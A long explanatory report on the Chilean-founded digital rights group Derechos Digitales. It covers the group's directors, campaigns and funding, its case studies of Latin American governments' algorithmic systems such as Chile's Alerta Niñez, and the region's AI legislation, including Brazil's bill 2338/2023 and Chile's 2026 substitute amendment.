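# Derechos Digitales: its leaders and its work on artificial intelligence in Latin America

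## Who has directed Derechos Digitales since its founding

Derechos Digitales is a non-profit organisation that began in Chile in 2005 and now works across Latin America. Its name is Spanish for "digital rights", which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to knowledge as they apply to digital technology. Its staff study how governments and companies use technology, run public campaigns and lobby lawmakers. Its co-executive directors are Juan Carlos Lara, a Chilean lawyer, and Jamila Venturini, a Brazilian journalist and researcher.

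In August 2026, the staff page of Derechos Digitales' website, *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*, listed both Lara and Venturini. They had also signed the opening remarks in Wahnish's *Anual Report 2025*, published in April 2026. Lara has a law degree from the University of Chile and a master's from the University of California, Berkeley. Venturini has a master's in social sciences from FLACSO Argentina, a graduate school, and has worked in civil society organisations for more than fifteen years. According to her OECD speaker biography, *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*, she is also a doctoral student at the University of Campinas in Brazil and a board member of Lavits, a network of surveillance researchers.

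At least three people directed the organisation before them.

| Director | Period |
|---|---|
| Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela | In post in May 2005; end date unclear |
| Claudio Ruiz | From about 2008 or earlier until about the end of 2016 |
| María Paz Canales | 2017 to August 2021 |
| Juan Carlos Lara and Jamila Venturini | Since 1 September 2021 |

### The succession

Álvarez, a law scholar at the University of Chile, is the earliest known director. In an essay for its twentieth anniversary, Derechos Digitales describes him as its founder and says he was director when he wrote an article on free expression in May 2005. How long he stayed is unclear. His time as director may have been short, since he was also legal adviser to Chile's culture minister from 2005 to 2010, according to his biography at Digitally Connected, a network on young people and digital media.

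The start of Ruiz's term is also undated, but it can be estimated from when he left. In December 2016 Creative Commons (2016), which publishes free licences that let authors share their work, announced that he was joining its staff as director of ecosystem strategy. According to a later Creative Commons biography, he was executive director of Derechos Digitales for more than eight years, so he started in about 2008 at the latest. He now sits on the board.

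Canales was executive director from 2017 to 2021, according to her World Health Organization biography, *Maria Paz Canales*. She was a lawyer who had worked on telecommunications, competition and data protection, and she had belonged to the founding group in 2005. The month she took over from Ruiz is unclear.

The co-directors who succeeded Canales started on 1 September, according to *The Start of a New Cycle*, Derechos Digitales' announcement of the change. The announcement doesn't give the year, but Canales's four-year term means it was 2021. The organisation said it was sharing the post because it had grown and wanted decision-making bodies with more capacity. The new directors' goal was to deepen the regional work and broaden the debate on technology policy from a Latin American perspective. Canales stayed on, and the 2023 staff list still includes her as coordinator of international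 affairs. She later became head of legal, policy and research at Global Partners Digital, another digital rights organisation.

Both successors already worked at Derechos Digitales. Lara had led research and public policy for at least five years. re:publica's *J. Carlos Lara*, his speaker page for a Berlin conference on digital society, lists him as research and policy manager in 2016. He was Research and Public Policy Director when he gave an interview to Cloudflare, an internet security company. Cloudflare dates the broadcast, Ponce de Leon and Lara's *Project Galileo Spotlight* (2024), to January 2024. But the two men talk on the eve of 5 May about a pandemic that has lasted "a year and a few months", so they recorded it in 2021, shortly before Lara's promotion. Venturini had been regional coordinator, the title given in *Jamila Venturini*, a page from the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington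 think tank.

### A university group and its founding year

Alberto Cerda, for years the organisation's director of studies, recalled that most of the founders were academics or students at the University of Chile's centre for computer law. He was speaking to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which Derechos Digitales belongs. He said the university's bureaucracy kept the group from reacting in time to political debates on internet regulation, and that it could move faster as a non-governmental organisation. Lara worked at the same centre as a research assistant, according to Necessary and Proportionate's *J. Carlos Lara*.

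Sources disagree on when Derechos Digitales was founded. The organisation's own texts give 2005. Cerda said 2003, as does the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet, in its biography of Ruiz. An older biography, P2P Foundation's *Claudio Ruiz*, says he joined in the second half of 2004, which implies that the group existed before 2005. Most likely, the group was active from about 2003 and took legal form in 2005. The anniversary essay supports this by referring to a "formal founding" in 2005.

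Sources also differ on who founded Derechos Digitales. Universidad de Chile's *Academics*, a staff list, describes Álvarez as founder, while OpenGlobalRights' *Claudio Ruiz* describes Ruiz as founder. Cerda refers to several founding members, and Canales was one of them, which suggests that Álvarez and Ruiz each belonged to a group of founders.

ANID's *Alberto Jacob Cerda Silva*, Cerda's entry in the register of Chile's national research agency, lists him as part-time director of studies from 2007 onwards, although the staff lists for 2023 to 2025 no longer include him. From 2014 to 2022 he also worked full time as a programme officer at the Ford Foundation, a US philanthropy that is among the organisation's largest donors. Ford's support predates his job there, as the foundation backed Cerda Silva and Ruiz Gallardo's *Internet, Copyright y Derecho* (2010), a book of their opinion pieces.

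### The copyright campaign

Derechos Digitales' first big project was bringing Creative Commons licences to Chile, according to its *20 years defending digital rights*. That project led the organisation into copyright law, where it developed the method it still uses.

Chile had recently signed a free trade agreement with the United States that required stricter protection of intellectual property. In 2007 the government of President Michelle Bachelet proposed a reform that would implement the agreement but also widen the exceptions, which let people use a protected work without its owner's permission. Librarians, public universities and independent publishers supported the wider exceptions, and Derechos Digitales supplied the legal expertise they lacked to argue for them in Congress.

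Ruiz told APC that the campaign combined legal argument and lobbying in Congress with a public effort under the slogan "No soy delincuente" ("I am not a criminal"). The public effort aimed to get people talking about a technical subject at what Ruiz called "the Sunday table". Information Activism's *No Soy Delincuente Campaign* reports that volunteers made short, funny videos with a well-known radio announcer, Jani Dueñas, about ordinary acts that were illegal under the existing 1970 law. Under that law, a person could not legally record an audiobook for blind people, and a teacher could not copy a literary text for a grammar class. Some politicians first heard about the issue from family and friends who had seen the videos.

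Congress passed the reform. Information Activism dates the vote to late 2009, but Ruiz recalled that the process began in 2007 and took more than three years, which points to 2010. It is hard to establish how much the campaign changed the outcome. Ruiz said that many lawmakers used its arguments and examples in their speeches on the day of the vote, which is a fair sign of influence. But the government's proposal already contained wider exceptions, and the accounts of the campaign's success come from its leaders and from a website that collects stories of effective activism.

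Later campaigns also combined research, legal action and publicity, with mixed results. Lara told Cloudflare that his favourite success was the defeat of a decree that would have made Chilean telecommunications companies keep detailed data on their customers' communications for two years. The organisation challenged the decree before the comptroller general, who reviews the legality of government acts, and gave the plan a name the public could remember. The comptroller rejected the decree. In 2015 two Santiago municipalities began flying surveillance balloons with high-resolution cameras over their streets. Derechos Digitales and other groups went to court to defend residents' privacy, but the Supreme Court ruled against them, as Derechos Digitales reported in its review of 2017.

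### From Chile to the region

For most of its first decade, the organisation worked on one country. Under Ruiz, it started a regional project in 2014 and opened an office in Mexico the following year, according to its *Reporte Anual 2015*. Lara also dates its first hire abroad to 2015. That year, the organisation coordinated a protest by Latin American groups against governments that had bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. It also helped the Paraguayan organisation TEDIC oppose an internet data retention bill, which Paraguay's Senate rejected.

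By the time of Lara's Cloudflare interview, Derechos Digitales had staff in Brazil, Uruguay, Colombia and El Salvador. In August 2026 its website listed seventeen people from nine countries, fewer than the "over 10 countries" in its introductory text. In a later interview with APC, Lara and Venturini said that the organisation had started without an explicit gender perspective, and that the growing number of women and LGBTQIA+ people on its staff and in its leadership had changed its priorities and choice of partners.

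The organisation now also distributes grants. In 2025 its Rapid Response Fund, which makes small grants to respond to urgent threats to digital rights, supported 16 of 77 applicants with more than US$90,000. A second fund, for longer projects, supported 9 of 118 with more than US$40,000.

### Board and funding

A board oversees the co-directors and, according to the 2021 announcement, chose them. Its three members are Flavio Tapia (president), Roberto Cerda (treasurer) and Claudio Ruiz (secretary). All three are Chilean, although the organization has grown across the region, and one is a former executive director. In 2023 the board also had a vice-president, Paula Jaramillo, who was on the staff at the same time. She is still on the staff but is no longer listed as a board member.

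Philanthropic foundations and international cooperation agencies fund Derechos Digitales, and outside auditors check its spending, according to the organisation's *How We Are Funded*. Its income rose from 999.5 million Chilean pesos in 2023 to 1,186.6 million in 2024, then fell by about 13 percent to 1,026.8 million in 2025. Each sum is worth a little over a million US dollars.

Internews Network, a US non-profit that supports independent media, provided 22.9 percent of Derechos Digitales' income in 2023, according to the organisation's *Reporte Anual 2023*. The Ford Foundation provided 22.4 percent, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, provided 15.6 percent. The Open Society Foundation, the New Venture Fund and the United Nations Population Fund gave smaller amounts. The *Memoria anual 2024* names Internews,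 Ford and IDRC again and adds others, such as the Mott Foundation and Omidyar Network. The donors named for those two years include no technology company or Latin American government, although "others" made up 17.4 percent of income in 2023. Cloudflare protects the organisation's website from attack free of charge. This funding gives Derechos Digitales some distance from the governments and companies it criticises, but leaves it dependent on a few foreign donors, three of which supplied about 61 percent of its income in 2023.

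It is less clear who funds the work on artificial intelligence. IDRC contributed about 156 million pesos in 2023, and Derechos Digitales belongs to two networks that IDRC supports. One of them, the Cyber Policy Centres, aims to strengthen research and advocacy on digital policy in the global South. But the annual accounts divide income by donor, not by project, so they don't show how much of IDRC's money went to AI research.

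### The turn to artificial intelligence

In 2015, under Ruiz, the organisation carried out an early study of automated decisions, examining how the automatic selection of job applicants could affect privacy under Chilean law. The Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Media Democracy Fund paid for it as one of twelve projects on the effects of big data.

Derechos Digitales began sustained work on AI in 2019, when Canales was executive director and Lara ran research. It started a programme called Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion, on how Latin American governments use AI in fields such as employment, education and security. The programme had produced ten case studies by the end of 2024. Canales's *What Do We Talk When We Talk About AI*, published in March 2020, is a short survey of algorithmic decision-making in the region and its effects on human rights. It belongs to *Latin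 America in a Glimpse*, the organisation's series on technology and rights in the region.

The title of Canales's paper raises a difficulty, because the organisation uses "artificial intelligence" as a broad label. The term covers language processing, machine learning (software that finds patterns in data), systems that predict risks, and automated decision-making, where software makes or prepares a decision about a person, whether or not it learns from data. Lara told Cloudflare that the programme looked at technologies sold or presented as AI, "regardless of whether they are actually artificial intelligence or not". This broad use makes sense because a family whose access to a state service depends on a computer's ranking has the same interest in a fair decision whether the program is a neural network or a simple formula. But a harm found in one of these systems may come from poor data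 or careless administration, and may reveal little about AI as an engineer would define it.

The breadth also suits the forums where the organisation argues, which consider whether a state has respected people's rights. In March 2025 it took part in a regional hearing on AI and human rights before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The commission is part of the Inter-American human rights system, which holds states in the Americas to their human rights duties through treaties, the commission and a court. Lara told Cloudflare that Derechos Digitales is an advocacy organisation and gathers evidence on these systems to change how officials adopt them.

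## How it judges governments' use of algorithms

When Derechos Digitales studies a government algorithm, it also studies the office that runs it, for reasons García (2024) explains in *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado*. The study, which Lara and Venturini supervised, brings together the ten cases that the Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion programme had published since 2021.

García's central idea is that a system's effect on people's rights depends on the data, institutions and people around it as well as on its code. Police records, for example, contain only incidents that someone reported and an officer wrote down, and they may include arbitrary arrests. A program that learns from those records can send more patrols to the wrong neighbourhood even if its code has no errors, and an expert who read only the code would miss the problem.

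### The method and the three tests

The researchers examined each system along five dimensions:

- National context: the country's population, its access to technology, and its social and economic conditions.
- Law and institutions: the rules that apply to the system and the bodies that supervise it.
- Data infrastructure: the quality of the databases, how well they connect, and how the state protects any personal data in them.
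- Decision process: what officials do with the system's output, and who answers for mistakes.
- Technical design: what the system does, what biases it may have, and whether it suits the aim of the policy.

The programme also assesses whether states considered legality, necessity and proportionality. Under Inter-American human rights law, a state may limit a right only if it meets these tests. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024), written for the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains them. Legality requires that the measure be based on a law passed by an elected legislature. The measure must also have a legitimate aim, such as public health, and be capable of achieving it. Necessity means that no equally suitable measure would restrict rights less. Proportionality means that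 the benefit justifies what people lose.

Inter-American bodies do not consider a measure necessary just because it is useful or convenient, so a ministry does not meet the necessity test by showing only that software saves time. García also holds that before states adopt a system, they must carry out a human rights impact assessment, a study of which rights the system may harm and how to prevent that harm.

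García takes this account of states' duties from Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, who consulted Venturini and cite the organisation's case studies. The two reports are therefore not independent, although the tests come from published court rulings and commission reports.

### A worked example: Alerta Niñez

Chile's Alerta Niñez ("child alert") estimates which children are at risk of having their rights violated, for instance through abuse or neglect, so that the state can offer help early. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021) traces it from a campaign promise by President Sebastián Piñera to a 2019 pilot in twelve municipalities.

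The Ministry of Social Development and Family invited bids in 2018. Its scoring rules gave 60 percent of the marks to the bidder's experience and 20 percent to the proposed method, and set no minimum ethical standard. The only bidders, Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology, jointly won the contract for 159 million pesos, or about US$231,000.

The developers began by combining records on about 3.9 million children under 16 from the civil registry, schools, an early-childhood programme, the register of households that seek state benefits, and SENAME, the national service for minors. They added census data on each child's neighbourhood and data on crimes recorded within 300 and 1,000 metres of the child's home. In total they had 280 variables per child.

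No database lists every violation of a child's rights, so they chose to predict contact with SENAME over a two-year period instead. The models best predicted one kind of contact, the child's separation from the family. The score therefore estimates how likely the state is to intervene, which may differ from how likely someone is to harm the child, since it leaves out abuse that nobody reports.

The developers then chose a statistical method called LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and drops those that add little. It produces a risk score, which estimates from past records how likely an event is for a person. In tests, the 5 percent of children with the highest scores included 40 to 78 percent of those the state later separated from their families, depending on the model and age group. But 5 percent of 3.9 million is about 196,000 children. Valderrama warns that many of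 those flagged would be false positives, meaning families who need no help, and notes that the developers did not publish a false positive rate.

Finally, the score goes to municipal children's offices, where it ranks cases by priority. It appears in one column beside other alerts, and the local coordinator and case managers decide whether to follow the ranking. They have less say over which children are on the list, because the calculation has already narrowed the group.

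Each of the five dimensions reveals something about this system:

- National context: poorer families use public services more, so the state holds more records on them. The model may overstate their risk and overlook children in richer homes.
- Law and institutions: Chile's data protection law dated from 1999 and had no authority to enforce it. The bill to create the children's offices had been in Congress since 2015, so the government built the tool before the law had defined its users.
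- Data infrastructure: crime data were missing for about two thirds of the children. The developers filled gaps with zeros, although they also added markers to show where data were missing.
- Decision process: staff can override the ranking. However, the fact sheet on the case by Valderrama records no public participation and no specific consent from families.
- Technical design: when the developers removed SENAME records from the model for all ages, the share of later separations it caught among children aged 0 to 3 fell from 69 to 40 percent. Much of the score's power therefore comes from a family's earlier contact with the service.

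The developers acknowledged the skew towards poorer families. They considered it less worrying than bias in, say, a parole tool, because a high score leads to an offer of voluntary help rather than punishment. Valderrama replies that families who never asked for help may find the contact invasive. The developers' argument is reasonable if a family can refuse without consequences, but weaker if refusing could make officials suspicious.

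García does not score any of the ten cases on the three tests, but Valderrama's evidence allows a rough assessment of this one. Legality looks weak, because a 2018 law gave the ministry only a general mandate to protect children's rights, and Congress had not yet passed the law on the local offices. The aim is clearly legitimate, and the model does identify many of the children whom the state later separates from their families. Necessity is unproven. The developers argued that predictive models were faster, cheaper and more accurate than human judgement, but that does not show that a less intrusive method, such as referrals from schools and clinics, would protect fewer children. Proportionality cannot be judged without knowing how many children the system helped and how many families it troubled needlessly. The government carried out no human rights impact assessment, which could have addressed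 these questions in advance.

The developers interviewed only five national experts or groups of experts, a number Valderrama criticises as low. One interview was with two members of Derechos Digitales' staff, including Patricio Velasco, who later helped coordinate the case studies.

### The other nine cases

In March 2026, Mantilla and Camacho summarised all ten cases in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, their response to a questionnaire from the Organization of American States' special rapporteur for freedom of expression.

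| Country and system | Purpose | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina: Boti | Answer Buenos Aires residents' questions on WhatsApp | Vague reasons for collecting personal data |
| Brazil: Auxilio de Emergencia | Select recipients of pandemic aid | Vast reach, but no human review of refusals |
| Brazil: SINE | Match workers with vacancies | Workers could not contest their profiles or matches |
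| Chile: Sistema Predictivo del Delito Urbano | Direct police patrols | Flawed crime records and no external audit |
| Colombia: Fiscal Watson | Link similar criminal complaints | Secret workings and no published results |
| Colombia: PretorIA | Help the Constitutional Court sort cases | No privacy harm found, but too little public information |
| Mexico: SATPE | Identify pupils in Guanajuato who may drop out | More awareness among staff, but no fall in dropout |
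| Paraguay: EmpleaPy | Connect job seekers and employers | No privacy policy or prior privacy analysis |
| Uruguay: Coronavirus UY | Track infections and offer remote care | Excluded people with poor internet access; no formal evaluation |

Brazil's Auxilio de Emergencia had the largest benefits and the best-documented harm. It paid 67.8 million people during the pandemic. More than 22 million registered within 24 hours of the app's launch on 7 April 2020, and payments began two days later. Officials could hardly have checked so many claims by hand, which is a good argument that automation was necessary.

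Dataprev, a state technology company, compared applicants' details across 34 databases. One of them, an employment register, used 2018 as its base year, so people who had since lost their jobs could still appear to be employed. They had no administrative way to challenge a refusal and had to go to court. By September 2020 there were almost 76,000 lawsuits. The public defender's office later gained access to a Dataprev system for filing challenges. The number of lawsuits is strong evidence of a serious fault, although it does not measure the error rate, since many people with a valid claim will not have sued and some who sued may not have qualified. The need for speed does not explain why the government provided no human review.

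It is unclear whether Guanajuato's SATPE suits its purpose. The system lists pupils at risk of dropping out, and schools are then supposed to help them stay. Mantilla and Camacho report that it made staff more aware of the problem without reducing dropout, though they give no figures. If they are right, the predictions may have been inaccurate, or schools may not have acted on them effectively, for example because they lacked staff.

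The method produced a partly favourable verdict on PretorIA, software that labels the texts of *tutela* rulings using categories that court staff define. The *tutela* is a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. Judges still choose which cases to review. The researchers found no harm to privacy, partly because the court already received the same documents before it had the software. But they objected that the court published little about how PretorIA works. This matters because the court selects few cases, and the selection process had faced allegations of manipulation and corruption.

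Paraguay's EmpleaPy is a hard case for the organisation's broad definition of AI. Ministry staff told the researchers that the platform did not yet use AI and that they grouped candidates and vacancies by hand. That is hard to reconcile with García's description of it as using semantic matching, which links related terms in two sets of data. The complaint that the site had no privacy policy is valid either way, but it would apply to any website that stores CVs.

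Chile's crime prediction system ran in 58 police stations. The University of Chile and the Carabineros, the national police, built it from reports and arrests for robbery and burglary, and from the locations of places such as banks, bus stops and cash machines. The fear is a feedback loop: police patrol an area more, record more crime there, and the system then sends them back. García says this could happen, while Mantilla and Camacho write more firmly that biased data exaggerate crime in some areas. Neither text gives a measurement of the effect. The evidence of poor data management is firmer, because Chile's comptroller general had identified weaknesses in how the police stored and secured their data.

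Some of the clearest evidence came from public oversight bodies. In 2022 a resident complained that anyone who knew a person's identity number and phone number could get that person's COVID-19 test result from Boti. The Buenos Aires ombudsman confirmed this and recommended changes. But on the day Coronavirus UY launched, Uruguay's data protection regulator ruled that the state could process health data without consent because of the emergency.

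### What ten cases can show

García describes the cases as exploratory. Staff at Derechos Digitales searched the web, government publications and reports by international bodies for systems, and mostly found incomplete information. Local researchers from universities, civil society and activism then investigated each case, relying heavily on freedom of information requests. Replies were often late or partial. The Buenos Aires government answered one request about Boti vaguely and had not answered a second when the research ended. In Chile, key officials at the ministry behind Alerta Niñez refused to be interviewed. Other projects disappeared before anyone could study them, because money ran out after the pilot or a new government had different priorities.

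Because the cases were chosen this way, they can show that a harm is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. Web searches tend to find systems that governments advertise and may miss those they keep quiet. Six of the ten cases come from Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and none from Central America or the Caribbean. Four of the systems were adopted or grew because of the pandemic, so they may reflect decisions made in an emergency.

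The finding on secrecy is the best supported, because the researchers tested it directly by requesting information in several countries, and they often failed to get it. García's claim that the region lacks adequate rules has outside support. In the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, no country in the region scored above 50 percent on human rights.

Proportionality requires weighing benefits against harms, but these studies examine the harms much more closely. None of the five dimensions measures whether a system improved a public service, although the fifth covers whether its design suits the policy. Mantilla and Camacho list benefits for every case, but these are mostly what officials promised or reported, such as EmpleaPy's 16,097 job referrals in six months. The studies also rarely compare a system with what came before it. Caseworkers and clerks make biased decisions too, so an imperfect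 algorithm may still be an improvement. Governments share the blame for these gaps, because they seldom publish evaluations.

### What has changed since

The evidence on individual systems is between two and five years old. Mantilla and Camacho do not give the current status of the ten systems they describe. Coronavirus UY and Auxilio de Emergencia were responses to the pandemic, but it is unclear which of the others still run. The undated fact sheet on Alerta Niñez describes it as a pilot. Similar modelling continues in the region. For example, Colombia's child-welfare institute, ICBF (2026), estimates the proportion of cases at high risk of maltreatment and sexual violence.

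In August 2024, Chile's Congress approved a data protection law that creates an enforcement agency, and the country's Transparency Council recommended that public bodies publish details of their automated systems, including any impact assessments. The law had not taken effect by March 2026. The council's recommendations are not binding, and it has not checked whether public bodies follow them.

Colombia went further in September 2025, when two oversight bodies, following a Constitutional Court ruling, issued a directive that binds the public administration. It requires agencies to analyse an algorithm's impact before using it, to publish its purpose, its developer and the types of data it uses, and to provide a contact for objections. If agencies comply, their algorithms will be much easier to study than Fiscal Watson was.

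Governments have also adopted more intrusive tools. Mantilla and Camacho report that police in Argentina and Peru have used facial recognition at protests without a prior impact assessment. As evidence of growing interest, they cite a count of 45 new facial recognition projects in the region between 2021 and 2025, against 38 from 2017 to 2019. But the second period is longer, and the yearly average fell from about 13 to 9.

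A case from Buenos Aires shows how proportionality can work in practice. The city used facial recognition to look for about 40,000 wanted people and, according to the groups that sued, processed the biometric data of more than 7.5 million people to do it. A court suspended the system in 2022, but the government has since tried to bring it back. Such disputes still depend largely on general privacy and transparency law. Mantilla and Camacho wrote that, by March 2026, no country in the region had passed clear and sufficient legislation on how the state develops, buys and uses AI.

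## What it says about the region's AI bills

As of 3 July 2026, researchers at the University of the Andes in Colombia had counted 716 AI rules and proposed rules in 23 countries and territories in the region, including 212 in Brazil, 126 in Mexico and 101 in Colombia, according to Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos' *Informe de Política Pública 1 Regulación de IA*. The total includes state and local measures as well as national ones, so it cannot be compared directly with the 79 bills that Smart and Montori, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found in official legislative databases in January 2025.

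Mantilla and Camacho divide this activity into two periods. From 2018 to mid-2023, governments mostly wrote non-binding national strategies and ethical frameworks. Since then, legislators have introduced many bills that copy the European Union's approach.

### Four kinds of AI law

That approach is risk-based regulation, which places heavier duties on AI systems that can do more harm and bans some uses. Bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay follow it, according to Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*. Peru already has such a law. It treats AI used to recruit or dismiss workers as high risk and requires human oversight, record-keeping and transparency about the algorithm, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 article.

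Other bills aim to promote AI, for example through tax breaks or by letting companies launch products without asking permission. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table AI Bills in Latin American Countries* (2025), the Colombian government's bill 43/2025 would offer tax benefits and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. The bill would also let the consumer and competition authority impose sanctions.

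A third group of laws deals with one harm at a time. In July 2026, Chile's deputies approved in general, with 128 votes, a bill against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). It would create a "right to digital integrity" and impose requirements on platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill is separate from Chile's general AI bill.

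Legislators can also create new crimes or increase sentences. Silva and Garcia's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America* analysed 124 bills from ten countries and found a significant number of criminal provisions. Criminal law suits cases where someone deliberately uses AI to hurt another person, but it is less useful when a government system makes a mistake. For example, the faulty checks in Brazil's emergency aid had no obvious culprit to prosecute, and a duty to offer human review would have helped the applicants more.

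### The 2026 study of Brazil, Colombia and Peru

In October 2026, Derechos Digitales published *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región* ("Where AI regulation is heading in the region"), a study of recent lawmaking in three countries. It examines which subjects reach the public agenda and which do not.

Derechos Digitales' main finding is that rules are becoming fragmented and reactive, while comprehensive bills stall or lose much of their scope. It also identifies serious gaps on disinformation, gender-based violence carried out through technology, and the environmental cost of AI, especially data centres' use of energy and water. It places these findings in the context of governments' growing geopolitical alignment and large technology companies' strong influence on their policies.

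Brazil's courts are an example of how AI regulation can fragment. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which regulates the judiciary, adopted its own rules on AI. They sort systems into excessive, high and low risk, and put a judicial committee in charge. The national AI bill uses different categories and gives supervision to other bodies, led by the data protection authority. Mantilla and Camacho point out that it is unclear how the two would fit together.

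The three countries are a reasonable choice for a study of the region's lawmaking, since they account for 386 of the 716 measures in the Andes count, or about 54 percent. But the study leaves out Mexico and Argentina, which have more measures than Peru, and also Chile. Smart (2025) compared bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru and also found varied models and differing degrees of coherence, which gives some outside support to the study's picture of fragmentation.

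The finding on gender-based violence is harder to reconcile with Silva and Garcia's study of ten countries, where protections for children and women were the most common kind. Both findings could be right, because the two studies cover different countries and a bill that punishes sexual deepfakes may do little about stalking or harassment. Still, counting bills that mention women would give a much more favourable picture than Derechos Digitales does.

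Narrow laws also have advantages. They are easier to draft and explain than a comprehensive bill, which protects nobody if it never passes, and legislators who disagree about AI in general may agree about deepfakes. But narrow laws follow public outrage. A deepfake law does not help a job seeker whom a matching system overlooks, and such cases rarely make the news.

The main measures in these countries and Chile have reached very different stages:

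| Country | Main measure | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; still under debate in March 2026 |
| Colombia | Government bill 43/2025 | Introduced in 2025; later progress unclear |
| Peru | Law of 2023, updated in 2025 | In force |
| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | In the Senate; government filed a replacement text on 4 December 2026 |

Derechos Digitales claims that no country in the region has clear and sufficient legislation on the state's use of AI, although Peru has an AI law. Mantilla and Camacho require such legislation to meet Inter-American standards on transparency and access to information, which an AI law may not do. But when making this claim, they discuss only Chile's transparency recommendations and Colombia's directive, and do not explain where Peru's law falls short.

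### Company pressure in Brazil

The organisation's most detailed evidence of corporate influence comes from Brazil. A commission of legal experts drafted the proposal behind bill 2338/2023, and Venturini co-wrote a 2024 analysis of who took part in the commission's public hearings. According to Mantilla and Camacho, the analysis found that the private sector, particularly large technology companies, dominated the discussions. The fast pace and short deadlines also made it hard for groups without previous experience to contribute.

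The pressure continued in Congress, where lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at least 83 visits to the committee handling the bill, according to a January 2026 investigation by the Brazilian outlet Aos Fatos, cited by Mantilla and Camacho. Several members then took more flexible positions, such as allowing AI for surveillance and public security or softening the rules to avoid driving away investment.

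Derechos Digitales had already reported in 2024 that lobbying by large technology companies changed the bill. An earlier version required assessments of a system's impact on rights, but lawmakers made them optional before the Senate vote. This matters because a company or ministry with a risky system has the least reason to volunteer for an assessment.

This evidence shows that companies had a great deal of access, but it shows less clearly how much influence they had. Some members of the committee may have held the same views before the visits, and the 83 visits matter more if other groups made far fewer. Companies have relevant knowledge and a legitimate interest in laws that affect them, and Derechos Digitales itself lobbies lawmakers. It objects partly to Brazil's lack of clear, transparent rules on lobbying, and that objection applies whichever side is lobbying.

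### Chile's bill and the plan to replace it

Chile's general AI bill dates from 2023. In 2024 President Gabriel Boric's government put forward a version that merged earlier proposals. In a summary for LACNIC, the regional internet address registry, Garcia describes working groups with many participants, but notes that their conclusions were not binding and that business played a leading part.

The bill follows the European model. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* outlines its main provisions:

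- It sorts AI systems into four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk.
- It bans systems that violate fundamental rights, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour, and manipulation that causes harm. It also bans real-time remote biometric recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.
- It sets strict limits and additional duties for AI used in education, employment, health and public order.
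- It creates a body to supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines.

The largest fine is 20,000 UTM, a unit that Chile adjusts for inflation and uses for taxes and fines. At early December 2026 values, that was about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.42 million. A fine of that size could ruin a small Chilean company but would have little effect on a global one.

The duties for two Chilean systems that Derechos Digitales studied would depend heavily on the bill's categories. The software that directs police patrols would presumably count as public order and face the stricter duties. Child protection is not among the four areas in the outline, so the treatment of Alerta Niñez would depend on the bill's detailed definitions.

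In August 2026, the government of President José Antonio Kast said it would file a substitute amendment, which would replace the whole text of Boric's bill. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruent" and objected to its European focus on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. The government looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which aim to encourage investment and innovation, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The following week, Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

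The amendment took longer than planned, partly because the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress raised technical, legal and fiscal problems with Lincolao's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute concerned 100 percent accelerated depreciation for technology firms. This would let them deduct the full cost of an investment from taxable profits at once instead of over several years, reducing tax revenue in the short term.

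The Senate's science committee had been waiting for the government's text. When it did not arrive, the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general, meaning its members agreed to legislate on the subject but had not settled the details. It set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments.

The government filed its amendment that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as an enabling framework law. It would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, and would leave penalties to existing general and sector-specific laws. It focuses strongly on the state. The tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain for later debate. Lincolao said the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

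As of 7 December, the Senate had two very different models before it. The older bill would create AI-specific duties and a body to enforce them. Under the amendment, a person harmed by an AI system would depend much more on laws such as Chile's new data protection act. The amendment focuses on the state, and its effect on the government systems in the organisation's case studies depends on whether it gives agencies real duties or mainly encourages them to use more AI.

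Chile's change of direction is also relevant to a wider disagreement about whether the region will adopt European-style AI law. Privacy professionals at a 2025 conference said this was unlikely, according to IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025). A year later, lawyers told the International Bar Association that the region was following the European model. Evidence supports both views, since many bills copy Europe but few have become law.

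### The case for binding law based on rights

Derechos Digitales' published arguments concern the region as a whole and Brazil in particular, so applying them to Chile's bill requires some inference. Mantilla and Camacho accept that laws on data protection, consumer rights, competition and copyright already apply to AI, but they argue that these laws need updating and that the state's own use of AI lacks clear rules.

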